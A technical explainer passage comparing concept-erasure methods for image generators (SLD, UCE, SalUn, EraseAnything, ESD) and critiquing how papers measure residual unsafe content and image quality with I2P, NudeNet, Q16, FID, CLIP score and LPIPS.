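# Removing unsafe content from image generators: how SLD, UCE, SalUn and EraseAnything work and compare

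## How text-to-image models work and what it means to remove a concept

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The widely used models learned from captioned images gathered from the web, and so learned to draw nudity, gore and other content that a publisher may not want. Since 2022 researchers have proposed many ways of suppressing such content in a model that has already been trained, and they usually compare a new method with a few older ones. Four methods often used as baselines in these comparisons are Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), Unified Concept Editing (UCE), SalUn (short for "saliency unlearning") and EraseAnything. SLD, UCE and SalUn work on Stable Diffusion, whose developers publicly released its weights (the numbers set by training) in 2022. EraseAnything works on Flux, a newer family of models built on transformers.

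### From a prompt to a picture

The base model, meaning the generator before any removal method is applied, is usually Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), which moved image generation out of pixel space. An autoencoder first learns to compress images into small arrays of numbers, called latents, and to rebuild images from them. The generator works only on latents.

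CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also documents version 1.4, includes the example prompt "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars". A text encoder (CLIP ViT-L/14, a network already trained to match images with captions) turns this prompt into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word. The program then fills a latent with random Gaussian noise. For a 512 by 512 pixel picture, the latent is 64 by 64 with four channels, or about 16,000 numbers in place of nearly 800,000 colour values.

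Next comes the repeated part. A network known as a U-Net receives the noisy latent, the number of the current step and the text vectors, and returns a noise prediction: its estimate of the noise in the latent. The program subtracts a portion of that estimate and passes the result back in, typically for about 50 rounds. During training the developers added known noise $\epsilon$ to the latents of real images and penalised the squared error of the prediction,

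$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\right],$$

where $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, $c$ the encoded prompt and $\theta$ the weights. After the last round the autoencoder's decoder turns the clean latent into pixels in a single pass.

The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, which sit at three levels of resolution, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes. Each layer computes

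$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,c,\quad V = W_V\,c,$$

with $\varphi(z_t)$ standing for the image features at that layer and $d$ for the length of the query and key vectors. Every location in the image forms a query and compares it with one key per text token. It then takes in a mixture of the tokens' values, weighted by how well the keys matched. The key matrix $W_K$ therefore governs which words a patch of the image responds to, and the value matrix $W_V$ governs what it receives from them. An editor who wants "nude" to mean something else to the U-Net can change these two matrices and leave the rest alone, which is what UCE does.

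One more ingredient makes the picture follow the prompt closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without a condition, simply by deleting the condition at random from some training examples. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 the developers dropped the text 10% of the time. At each generation step the U-Net then runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one ($\varnothing$), and the program combines the two predictions:

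$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big].$$

This is classifier-free guidance. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values push the prediction further in the prompt's direction, which produces cleaner and more typical images but less variety; the model card's sample code uses 7.5. Ho and Salimans write the rule as $(1+w)$ times the conditional prediction minus $w$ times the unconditional one, so their $w$ equals $\alpha - 1$, and a guidance setting copied from a paper may need converting. The bracketed difference is a direction that represents whatever the prompt describes, and a program can subtract it as easily as add it.

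### Why the models produce unsafe images

Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a public collection of web images with captions. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) reports that the collection's creators tagged potentially inappropriate images but left them in, partly to help safety research, and that Stable Diffusion's developers kept them too. The developers first trained the model on the whole English-language portion, more than 2.32 billion pairs, and then on subsets chosen for resolution and aesthetic score. According to the model card, the data "contains adult material" and the model is unfit for products without further safety measures.

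Schramowski and colleagues traced one association from the training data to the model's output. Of the 100 training images closest to the phrase "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. They then had Stable Diffusion generate 100 images for each country from the same kind of phrase. Over 75% of the images for Japan contained nudity, compared with an average of 35%. A list of forbidden words would not have caught these prompts, because they don't ask for nudity.

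### Where a developer can intervene

The obvious remedy is to remove unsafe images from the training data, which Stability AI tried with Stable Diffusion 2.0. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a set of real user prompts likely to yield unsafe images. An automatic detector found exposed body parts in 796 of version 1.4's images and 417 of version 2.0's, a reduction of a little under half. Retraining also takes a lot of computing. The model card lists 150,000 GPU-hours for training version 1, and Gandikota and colleagues give the same figure for the retraining. *VisualErase* (2026) still describes exhaustive filtering of web-scale data as hard.

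A developer can also check the finished image. Stable Diffusion shipped with a safety checker, a classifier that withholds pictures it flags. Such a filter is useful on a company's own servers, because users see only the images that pass. It protects very little when the weights are public, because the checker is separate code that runs after the generator, and anyone running the program can delete the call to it. Gandikota and colleagues cite a tutorial advertised as a five-second way to remove it, and Schramowski and colleagues found a public image site that produced, apparently without restriction, pictures the checker would have withheld.

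Between data and filter lie the generation step and the weights. SLD acts on the generation step: it adds a term to the guidance sum that pushes each noise prediction away from a written list of unsafe concepts. This needs no training, but it has the filter's weakness, since a user with the weights can run the ordinary sum instead. UCE, SalUn and EraseAnything alter the weights, so that the altered model is the one people download. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced, does so as well and appears beside the four in many comparisons. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort methods by how they arrive at the change, and their categories extend easily to EraseAnything:

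| Method | What it changes | How it arrives at the change |
|---|---|---|
| SLD | The guidance sum at each step; no weights | A fixed rule during generation |
| UCE | Key and value matrices in cross-attention | One closed-form calculation |
| SalUn | The weights most tied to the concept | Fine-tuning |
| EraseAnything | A small adapter added to a Flux-type model | Fine-tuning |
| ESD | Cross-attention layers, or the U-Net's other layers | Fine-tuning |

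An edited model has no separate safety feature that a user can turn off, but attacks can still bring erased concepts back. Kim and Qi devote part of their survey to these attacks. Gandikota and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that nobody can circumvent their erasure, even with access to the weights.

### Erasing a concept and unlearning data

Papers use "concept erasure" and "unlearning" almost interchangeably for these methods. "Unlearning" originally referred to making a trained model comply with data-protection law, which gives people a right to have their data deleted. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu et al., 2023) formalizes the problem by splitting the training set $D$ into a forget set $D_f$, the examples to remove, and a remain set $D_r$, everything else. Exact unlearning trains a new model from scratch on $D_r$ alone. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model's weights, aiming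 to match the retrained model with far less computation.

A model retrained without the concept is the gold standard because it shows what successful removal should produce. Fan and colleagues could build one for a small generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled photographs. After they retrained it without the airplanes, the generator produced unrelated images when asked for an airplane and drew the other classes as well as before.

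No such retrained reference exists for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion. As Gandikota and colleagues point out, a model may have learned a visual concept from a large and unknown part of its training data, so nobody can specify $D_f$. Stable Diffusion 2.0 comes closest, but it is a poor reference because it also uses a different text encoder, and those 417 images remained despite its data filtering. Researchers therefore have to judge concept erasure by the model's output. Kim and Qi require that a prompt naming the concept not produce an image typical of it. A model can pass this test on every prompt tried and still retain in its weights most of what it needs to generate the concept.

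Researchers disagree about how different concept erasure and unlearning are. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, argue that they differ fundamentally in aim and method, while Fan and colleagues treat erasure as a case of unlearning and use the same algorithm for both. On either view, SLD fits poorly with the other methods because it changes no weights, so the underlying model has unlearned nothing. A results table that lists SLD as an unlearning method is comparing a generation setting with altered models. That comparison is fair for a company that controls how its model runs, but misleading for a model that the public can download.

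Xie and colleagues also state that erasure assumes concepts are at least partly disentangled inside the model, so that an editor can suppress one without affecting related ones. Where nudity shares internal components with skin, bodies or classical sculpture, removing it will damage those concepts too.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and the ESD loss

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model, usually for a short time and towards a narrow goal. It can update every weight or only a chosen few. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights. It adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$, and trains only $B$ and $A$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, this means training 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The two thin matrices, called an adapter, can be distributed as a small separate file, but users can then leave it off. A publisher who wants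 the change to stay must therefore add $BA$ into $W$ before release.

ESD is a fine-tuning method, and it needs no images, only the name of the concept. Gandikota and colleagues begin from the distribution they would like the edited model to have:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is a frozen copy of the base model, $\theta$ the model in training, $c$ the concept and $\eta$ the strength of the erasure. An image becomes less probable the more recognisably it shows $c$. Bayes' rule rewrites $P(c \mid x)$ in terms of $P(x \mid c)$ and $P(x)$. A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to a scaling factor, an estimate of the gradient of a log-probability, so the division above turns into a subtraction of noise predictions, and the loss becomes

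$$\mathcal{L}_{ESD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t) - \eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]\Big)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

The target inside the large brackets is the guidance formula with $-\eta$ in place of $\alpha$. In each training step, the model being trained generates a partly denoised latent for a prompt such as "nudity". The frozen copy predicts the noise in this latent with and without the prompt, and the formula combines the two predictions into the target. One gradient update then moves the trained model's prediction for "nudity" towards this target. The original recipe uses 1,000 such updates, one latent at a time, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. If the prediction for the empty prompt has not changed, ordinary guidance at $\alpha = 7.5$ later pushes the image away from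 the concept 7.5 times as hard as the target alone would.

The choice of layers matters as much as the loss. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so it erases a concept mainly when the prompt names it. This suits artistic styles, because it removes the effect of "Van Gogh" in a prompt without affecting other painters' names. ESD-u trains the U-Net's remaining layers, which contribute to a visual concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity because many prompts that produce nudity never use the word. Using it, they reduced the 796 images to 134.

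Nothing in the loss protects other content. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, which introduced ESD, reports that at $\eta = 1$, ESD-u removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ten ordinary object classes by 7%. At $\eta = 3$ the figures were 88% and 14%, and at $\eta = 10$ they were 92% and 34%. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 therefore removed nine percentage points more nudity but made the accuracy loss almost five times as large. Whole objects were harder still to erase. When each of the ten classes was erased in turn, average recognition fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased class and from 78.2% to 63.2% for the other nine. Erasing churches mostly failed, removing little more than their crosses.

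ESD is still used as a baseline, but the name covers more than one recipe. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs ESD-x with 200 updates for each erasure in a sequence, at ten times the original learning rate. Readers need to know the variant, $\eta$ and the training schedule to interpret a score reported for "ESD". *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which works on flow-matching models, states the loss and the two variants for its baseline.

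Flow-matching models such as Flux predict a velocity instead of noise. The velocity is the direction in which to move the developing image at each step. EraseAnything applies the ESD target to velocities, trains only LoRA adapters, and adds loss terms to protect other content. Its successor from the same team, *EraseAnything++* (2026), extends the approach to video.

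## Measuring how much unsafe content remains and how much quality is lost

To test a removal method, researchers choose prompts that lead the base model to produce unsafe images, run the base model and each altered model on them, and check the images with an automatic detector. They also generate images from harmless captions, usually from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with written descriptions. They measure these images' quality, agreement with the caption, or distance from the base model's output.

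Every model should start from the same random seeds, so that differences caused by chance aren't mistaken for effects of the removal method. The seed fixes the initial noise, which strongly influences an image's composition, so two models that share a seed should produce very similar images wherever the removal has had no effect. For the test on harmless prompts, *VisualErase* specifies 30,000 COCO captions, 50 denoising steps, a guidance scale of 7.5, and the same seeds and starting latents for every model.

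The test includes harmless prompts because a broken model could score well on an unsafe-content detector alone. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) tried an edit that pushes the text encoder's early response to the unwanted concept in random directions. It cut the failure rate on 931 unsafe prompts from 24.81% to 0.75%. But on 1,000 COCO captions, the score for how well a picture matches its caption fell from 0.310 to 0.187, and they describe the images as substantially degraded.

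### The I2P prompts

Most of these tests use I2P, which Schramowski and colleagues built for the paper that introduced SLD. They first tried an existing set of offensive sentences written to test language models, but Stable Diffusion often produced pictures of jumbled letters from those. They instead used prompts that people had written for an image generator, which they found on Lexica, a searchable site that stores images and prompts from Stable Diffusion's official Discord server.

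They defined seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They searched Lexica with 26 keywords and phrases by their own count (their appendix lists 25), such as "bullying", "eating disorder" and "vandalism", and collected the prompts behind the top 250 images for each. Lexica compares the search phrase with the stored images, not with the wording of the prompts, so a prompt was collected because of the picture it had produced. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained, averaging about 20 tokens and each belonging to at least one category.

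This way of searching found prompts that can produce unsafe images without seeming toxic, which is the set's most useful property. An automatic toxicity scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, yet Schramowski and colleagues' detectors flagged 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them. The search also brought in many prompts that usually give harmless results, and a prompt for a picture of theft is of little use in a test of nudity.

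Papers use different parts of I2P. To test the removal of nudity, *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used all 4,703 prompts, generating one image for each. Lee and colleagues used their subset of 931, and *Empty Space* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) used only 142 prompts related to nudity. The choice greatly affects the baseline. Unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 66.9% of the 142 prompts, while Lee and colleagues recorded 24.81% for unaltered Stable Diffusion on their 931. A 20% failure rate after removal would therefore be a large improvement on the 142 prompts but a small one on the 931.

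Small differences between methods are also harder to detect with fewer images. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt, or 47,030 for each setting. The I2P rates in *Empty Space* all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 142, so one image changes a rate by 0.7 percentage points. At a failure rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error for 142 images is about ±7 points. Using the same prompts and seeds for both methods reduces the uncertainty in the comparison, but a gap of three or four points on 142 images is still weak evidence that one method is better.

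### What NudeNet counts

The standard detector for nudity is NudeNet, which labels the body parts it finds in an image and gives each label a confidence between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the test must choose the confidence threshold for counting a detection. An exposed breast detected with a confidence of 0.5 counts as nudity at a threshold of 0.45 but not at 0.6. Novello and Tonello use 0.6, as do Li and colleagues. A lower threshold catches more partly hidden or stylised nudity but raises more false alarms. Dividing by the base model's count doesn't cancel the threshold's effect, because removal methods often leave blurred or half-covered remnants, which NudeNet detects with the lowest confidence.

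The list of body parts matters even more. Li and colleagues count nine exposed parts: female and male breasts, female and male genitalia, buttocks, anus, feet, armpits and belly. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia and deliberately excluded other provocative images. A picture of a woman in a bikini on a beach can get three labels under the longer list and none under the shorter one.

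A results table in *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such choices matter. It lists NudeNet's detections on I2P in eight categories, at a threshold of 0.6. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the entries are 169 armpits, 172 bellies, 40 buttocks, 81 feet, 283 female breasts, 24 female genitalia, 41 male breasts and 8 male genitalia. These add up to 818, but the "Total" column gives 406, which the text describes as the number of nudity detections.

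The most likely explanation is that the total counts images. A picture of a naked person adds to the count in several categories but is only one unsafe image. Novello and Tonello print a table with the same design for Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model, in which the parts sum to 104 and the total is 61, and they state that the total is the number of images containing nudity. The rest of the *Uni-AdaVD* table is consistent with this explanation. In every row, the total lies between the largest category and the sum of all eight, and in the row for SalUn, where NudeNet found only five body parts, the sum and the total are both 5.

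Recounting two rows of the table by different rules gives the following figures.

| What counts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | After ESD | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every detected part, all eight categories | 818 | 118 | 14.4% |
| Detected parts without feet, armpits and belly | 396 | 46 | 11.6% |
| Exposed genitalia only | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| Images with at least one detected part | 406 | 83 | 20.4% |

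Feet, armpits and bellies make up more than half of the base model's detections, and genitalia less than 4%. The measured reduction also depends on whether you count body parts or images. ESD removed 86% of the detected body parts but only 80% of the flagged images, because the images still flagged showed about 1.4 parts on average, compared with 2.0 for the base model. A method that covers a breast and leaves the belly bare reduces the number of detected parts but not the number of flagged images.

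Harmless skin makes up an even larger share of the count on Flux. In Zhou and colleagues' results for the unaltered Flux model, armpits, bellies and feet account for 574 of 857 detections, and genitalia for 13. A method could halve the total on Flux largely by drawing people in clothes that cover more of their armpits, bellies and feet.

Raw counts from different papers also can't be compared directly. For the unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4, Gandikota and colleagues report 796, while *Uni-AdaVD* reports 406. A gap between an old baseline's published count and a new method's count may therefore come from different detector settings. It is safer to compare each method with the base model in the same table, after checking which labels and unit the table uses.

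### Q16 and the other kinds of unsafe content

NudeNet can't detect violence, hate or self-harm. For these, papers use Q16, a classifier built on CLIP, the network behind Stable Diffusion's text encoder. People in the United States rated its training images from 1 ("immoral/blameworthy") to 5 ("moral/praiseworthy"), and Q16 was trained to flag those with an average rating below 2.5. The training images included almost no explicit nudity, so Q16 is poor at detecting it. Schramowski and colleagues therefore ran both detectors and called an image inappropriate if either one flagged it.

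Q16 also flags many harmless images. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that its false-positive rate roughly equals the 9% that remained under SLD's strongest setting, so a model that produced nothing objectionable would still score about 9%. If the detectors miss nothing and wrongly flag 9% of harmless images, the base model's 39% corresponds to about 33% truly inappropriate images, and a method's score of 13% to about 4%. The method has then reduced inappropriate images by almost nine tenths, rather than the two thirds that the raw scores suggest. Below about 10%, differences between methods may reflect little more than Q16's false positives.

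False alarms distort a second measure from the same paper, the expected maximum inappropriateness, even more. It estimates the share of inappropriate images in the worst batch someone will get when trying 25 prompts, which is 96% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Because the measure is a maximum, each extra prompt adds another chance for a detector error to raise it. With 200 prompts from the "shocking" category, even SLD's strongest setting comes close to 100%. Schramowski and colleagues attribute much of this to Q16's false positives and give only the 25-prompt figures in their main results.

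Zhou and colleagues also report Q16 rates for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, without NudeNet. The two sets of results for the same unaltered model differ widely.

| Category | Flagged by Q16 or NudeNet (Schramowski and colleagues) | Flagged by Q16 (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40% | 20.9% |
| Harassment | 34% | 17.6% |
| Violence | 43% | 38.2% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 35.7% |
| Sexual | 35% | 51.7% |
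| Shocking | 52% | 44.4% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 16.1% |

Dropping NudeNet can't explain the gap. Any image that Q16 flags also counts under the either-detector rule, so with everything else equal, the rate in the middle column would be at least as high as the rate from Q16 alone. For sexual content, the middle column is almost 17 points lower. Something else must differ between the papers, perhaps the version or threshold of Q16, the selection of prompts or the generation settings. In the hate category, the unaltered model in one paper scores about as well as a moderately effective removal method in the other.

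### Vision-language judges

NudeNet and Q16 detect unsafe content but don't measure image quality, and careful settings can't fix this. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) found that both often classify meaningless noise as safe. A model ruined by too much editing can therefore get a perfect safety score.

To fix this, they replace the yes-or-no detector with a vision-language model, which takes an image and written instructions and answers in text. It labels each picture Safe, Partial, Full or NotRelevant. The first three labels grade how much of the unsafe concept remains, and NotRelevant keeps images that no longer relate to the prompt from counting as successes. For nudity, checking whether the picture still contains a person is simpler and serves part of the same purpose. If someone asks for a portrait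 and gets an empty landscape, NudeNet detects no nudity, but the image generator has not learned to draw clothed people.

*VisualErase* abandons NudeNet for the opposite reason. The detector raised too many false alarms, flagging censored and non-explicit pictures as nude. The paper instead uses a judge built on LlavaGuard, a vision-language model made for safety screening, to check whether an image shows recognisable explicit nudity. This judge accepts a blurred torso, which NudeNet often flags.

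The definition is reasonable, since a publisher mostly cares about what a viewer can make out, but it also favours the method under test. *VisualErase* reports that its method sometimes adds clothes to the figure and sometimes covers the body with a blur or a censor-like texture. A judge that looks for recognisable anatomy counts the blurred bodies as safe. The authors handled a similar problem differently in their test on celebrity faces. An automatic face-matcher counted eight pictures as successful recoveries of an erased celebrity, and the authors saw no resemblance in any of them but published the uncorrected rates. For nudity, readers should look for NudeNet figures alongside the judge's before comparing *VisualErase* with older work.

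Scores from vision-language judges depend on which model is used and how its instructions are worded, so two papers that both report a "VLM score" may be less comparable than two that both use NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6. Whichever detector is used, a low failure rate on I2P only describes results on ordinary prompts. Researchers test deliberately hostile prompts separately and report an attack success rate.

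### FID and its reference images

The most common score for the harmless images is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares two collections of pictures as wholes. A program feeds every image through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and keeps the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before its final answer. For each collection it calculates the mean $\mu$ of these vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers vary together. The distance is

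$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID means two collections of images are more alike, and the FID is zero when their means and covariances are the same. The formula doesn't pair individual images or use their captions.

The meaning of an FID score depends on the reference images the model's output is compared with. In *VisualErase*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 14.0, so the reference images must be real photographs, and the score measures how far the base model's images are from them. The *Uni-AdaVD* table leaves the base model's cell blank, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues compared each altered model with the base model's own images, since the base model would then score zero.

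The two versions can lead to different conclusions about whether a method did any harm. After removing nudity with ESD, the altered model scores 13.6 against photographs in *VisualErase*, slightly better than the base model. In *Uni-AdaVD*, ESD scores 17.68 against the base model's own images, which looks like a sizeable change. An edit may make the output plainer and more photographic, which brings it closer to photographs but further from what the base model used to draw. A developer who wants customers to notice no change needs the second version, because the first measures realism and an altered model can beat the original on it.

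FID also depends on the number of images. Calculating it involves estimating a covariance matrix with about four million entries, and errors in that estimate raise the score when the sample is small. Li and colleagues compared their outputs with real images from a 10,000-image COCO set and reported scores between 30.86 and 35.94 for six methods of erasing guns. The scores for nudity removal in *VisualErase*, which used 30,000 images, are mostly between 13 and 16. Sample size explains only part of this gap, because the papers also differ in base model and erased concept, but the gap isn't evidence that picture quality differs. Novello and Tonello avoid the bias by using the Kernel Inception Distance, a related measure whose expected value doesn't depend on the number of images.

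FID also may not reflect the image quality people perceive. Schramowski and colleagues found that SLD's "strong" setting raised FID from 14.43 to 18.28. They then showed paid raters pairs of images, one from the base model and one from SLD, and asked which had higher quality, with "indifferent" as a third option. About 63% of the answers rated the SLD image as better or equal. The researchers interpreted this as a slight preference for SLD, but the figure counts every tie in SLD's favour. If a quarter of the answers were ties and the rest split evenly, it would be 62.5%. The percentage alone is therefore good evidence that SLD did not severely reduce visible quality, but it does not show that SLD improved it.

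Li and colleagues also point out that most harmless COCO captions are only weakly related to the erased concept, so the average score can stay steady even if images of closely related concepts get worse.

### CLIP score and LPIPS

The CLIP score tests whether a picture shows what its caption describes. CLIP turns the image $x$ and the caption $c$ into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

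$$\text{CLIP}(x,c)=\frac{E_I(x)\cdot E_T(c)}{\|E_I(x)\|\,\|E_T(c)\|}.$$

A higher CLIP score means the image matches its caption better. Scores fall in a narrow range, so small differences matter. In *VisualErase*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 26.6, and the most damaged of the models altered to remove nudity scores 23.7. *VisualErase* multiplies the cosine similarity by 100, whereas Lee and colleagues report it unscaled, with 0.310 for their base model. Even after rescaling, the two papers' scores aren't fully comparable, because the captions differ and the CLIP versions may differ too.

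Schramowski and colleagues report a CLIP *distance*, for which lower is better. It is 0.75 for their base model and 0.76 for SLD's strongest setting, so SLD very slightly worsened the match with the caption. A reader who mistakes these distances for ordinary CLIP scores, for which higher is better, will think SLD improved the match. If the distance is one minus the cosine, as the size of the numbers suggests, the corresponding scores are about 0.25 and 0.24.

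Whether a low CLIP score is good also depends on the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues erase the cartoon dog Snoopy from Flux, they want a low score on prompts that name Snoopy, because a poor match means that the dog is gone. A low score on captions unrelated to Snoopy means that the erasure damaged the model.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares images in pairs. For each caption, the program takes the base model's picture $x$ and the altered model's picture $x'$, made from the same seed, and passes both through a trained vision network. At every layer $l$ and every position $(h,w)$ it measures the difference between the two sets of normalised features $\hat y$:

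$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x')=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y'^{\,l}_{hw}\right)\right\|_2^2.$$

The weights $w_l$ come from human judgements of which images look alike, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. Identical images score zero. Zhou and colleagues add SSIM, an older pairwise measure based on local brightness, contrast and structure. A higher SSIM means the images are more alike.

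Pairwise scores such as LPIPS show changes that FID averages out, but they don't distinguish a loss of quality from a harmless change. If the altered model draws an equally good dog facing the other way, LPIPS rises. A high LPIPS with a steady CLIP score suggests that the pictures are different but still fit their captions. When both scores get worse, as in Lee and colleagues' failed edit, where LPIPS reached 0.60, the model has lost the ability to follow captions. LPIPS is only meaningful if both models use the same seeds, because with different seeds even the base model would score badly against its own pictures.

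### Unlearning accuracy

For objects and artistic styles, which a classifier can label, many papers report unlearning accuracy instead of a count of unsafe images. The term comes from work on image classifiers, where it means one minus the model's accuracy on the forget set. In image generation, the evaluator prompts the altered model for the erased class, and unlearning accuracy is the share of the resulting images that a separate classifier does not assign to that class. For example, ESD's 12.6% recognition rate for erased objects corresponds to an unlearning accuracy of 87.4%.

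The term "accuracy" is misleading here because any wrong answer raises the score. A model that returns static for every prompt scores close to 100%, so results also need a figure for the classes that the model should have kept. UnlearnCanvas, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues use for objects and styles, suits this purpose because it pairs each of 60 painting styles with each of 20 kinds of object. After removing one style, an evaluator can ask for the same objects in the other 59 and check whether each picture shows the right style and object.

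## Safe Latent Diffusion: steering away from unsafe content during generation

SLD gives classifier-free guidance a second direction, which runs from "no prompt" to the list of unsafe concepts. To change the picture as little as possible, Schramowski and colleagues subtract this direction only in the parts of the latent where a threshold test indicates that the prompt is leading towards unsafe content.

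### One denoising step

At each step the U-Net runs three times on the same noisy latent: with an empty prompt, with the user's prompt and with the unsafe-concept text. Call the three noise predictions $\epsilon_\varnothing$, $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_S$. Each is an array of about 16,000 numbers, and SLD handles every number, or element, separately. It first takes the difference $d = \epsilon_p - \epsilon_S$ and turns it into a weight:

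$$\mu = \begin{cases}\min(1,\; s_S\,|d|) & \text{if } d < \lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the threshold and $s_S$ the safety guidance scale. The Strong setting uses $\lambda = 0.025$ and $s_S = 2{,}000$. An element with a difference of 0.0001 is below the threshold and gets a weight of 2,000 × 0.0001 = 0.2. A difference of −0.01 is also below the threshold and gives 2,000 × 0.01 = 20, which is capped at 1. A difference of 0.03 is above the threshold, so the weight is 0 and SLD leaves that element alone. Strong works almost like an on-off switch, because any difference that is below the threshold and at least 0.0005 in size gets the maximum weight of 1.

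The test is one-sided. A difference of −0.03 gets full weight and +0.03 gets none, although the two predictions are equally far apart in both cases. For a harmless prompt unrelated to the unsafe-concept text, roughly half the differences should be negative by chance, so SLD alters harmless images too. If the prompt were the unsafe-concept text itself, every difference would be zero, and so would every weight.

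The published formula for the weight contains an error that matters to anyone implementing it. Schramowski and colleagues print $\max(1, |\phi|)$, with $\phi = s_S\,d$, which would make 1 the smallest weight instead of the largest. The difference of −0.01 would get a weight of 20, and 0.0001 would get 1. The formula should use a minimum instead of a maximum, because they write that they clip the factor to avoid image artifacts and that a larger scale only sets more values to 1. The code in Diffusers, Hugging Face's open-source library for running image generators, also multiplies the absolute difference by the scale and clamps the result at 1.0, as an annotated copy of the source, *diffusers 源码解析 五十*, shows. The pseudo-code in the SLD paper's appendix repeats the wrong formula and also omits $\epsilon_\varnothing$ from the final sum.

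The weight then multiplies the unsafe direction, and the result enters the guidance sum:

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing) + s_m\,\nu_t, \qquad \tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + \alpha\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing - \gamma_t).$$

With $\gamma_t = 0$ this is ordinary guidance at scale $\alpha$. The term $\nu_t$ is momentum, a running average of earlier corrections that starts at zero and follows

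$$\nu_{t+1} = \beta_m\,\nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\,\gamma_t.$$

During the first $\delta$ steps, called the warm-up, the sampler leaves $\gamma_t$ out of the guidance sum but keeps updating the momentum. These early steps settle the composition, so a longer warm-up keeps the image closer to what the base model would have drawn. After the warm-up, the accumulated momentum strengthens the guidance away from unsafe content that formed during those steps.

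If an element receives the same push $g$ at every step, its correction grows towards $g/(1-s_m)$. The Strong setting has $s_m = 0.5$, so the correction approaches $2g$, and the first one applied after the seven warm-up steps is already about $1.7g$. Schramowski and colleagues warn that values of $s_m$ above 0.5 can cause visible artifacts.

### The unsafe-concept text and the four settings

The standard text is a list of 20 terms modelled on the content policies of commercial generators such as DALL-E. It runs from "hate, harassment, violence" through "nudity", "blood", "drug use" and "weapons" to "brutality, cruelty". The Diffusers version, documented in Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, adds "an image showing" before the list. An operator can add or delete terms without retraining the model.

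Four presets control how aggressively SLD acts on the list.

| Setting | Warm-up steps $\delta$ | Scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum scale $s_m$ | Momentum decay $\beta_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

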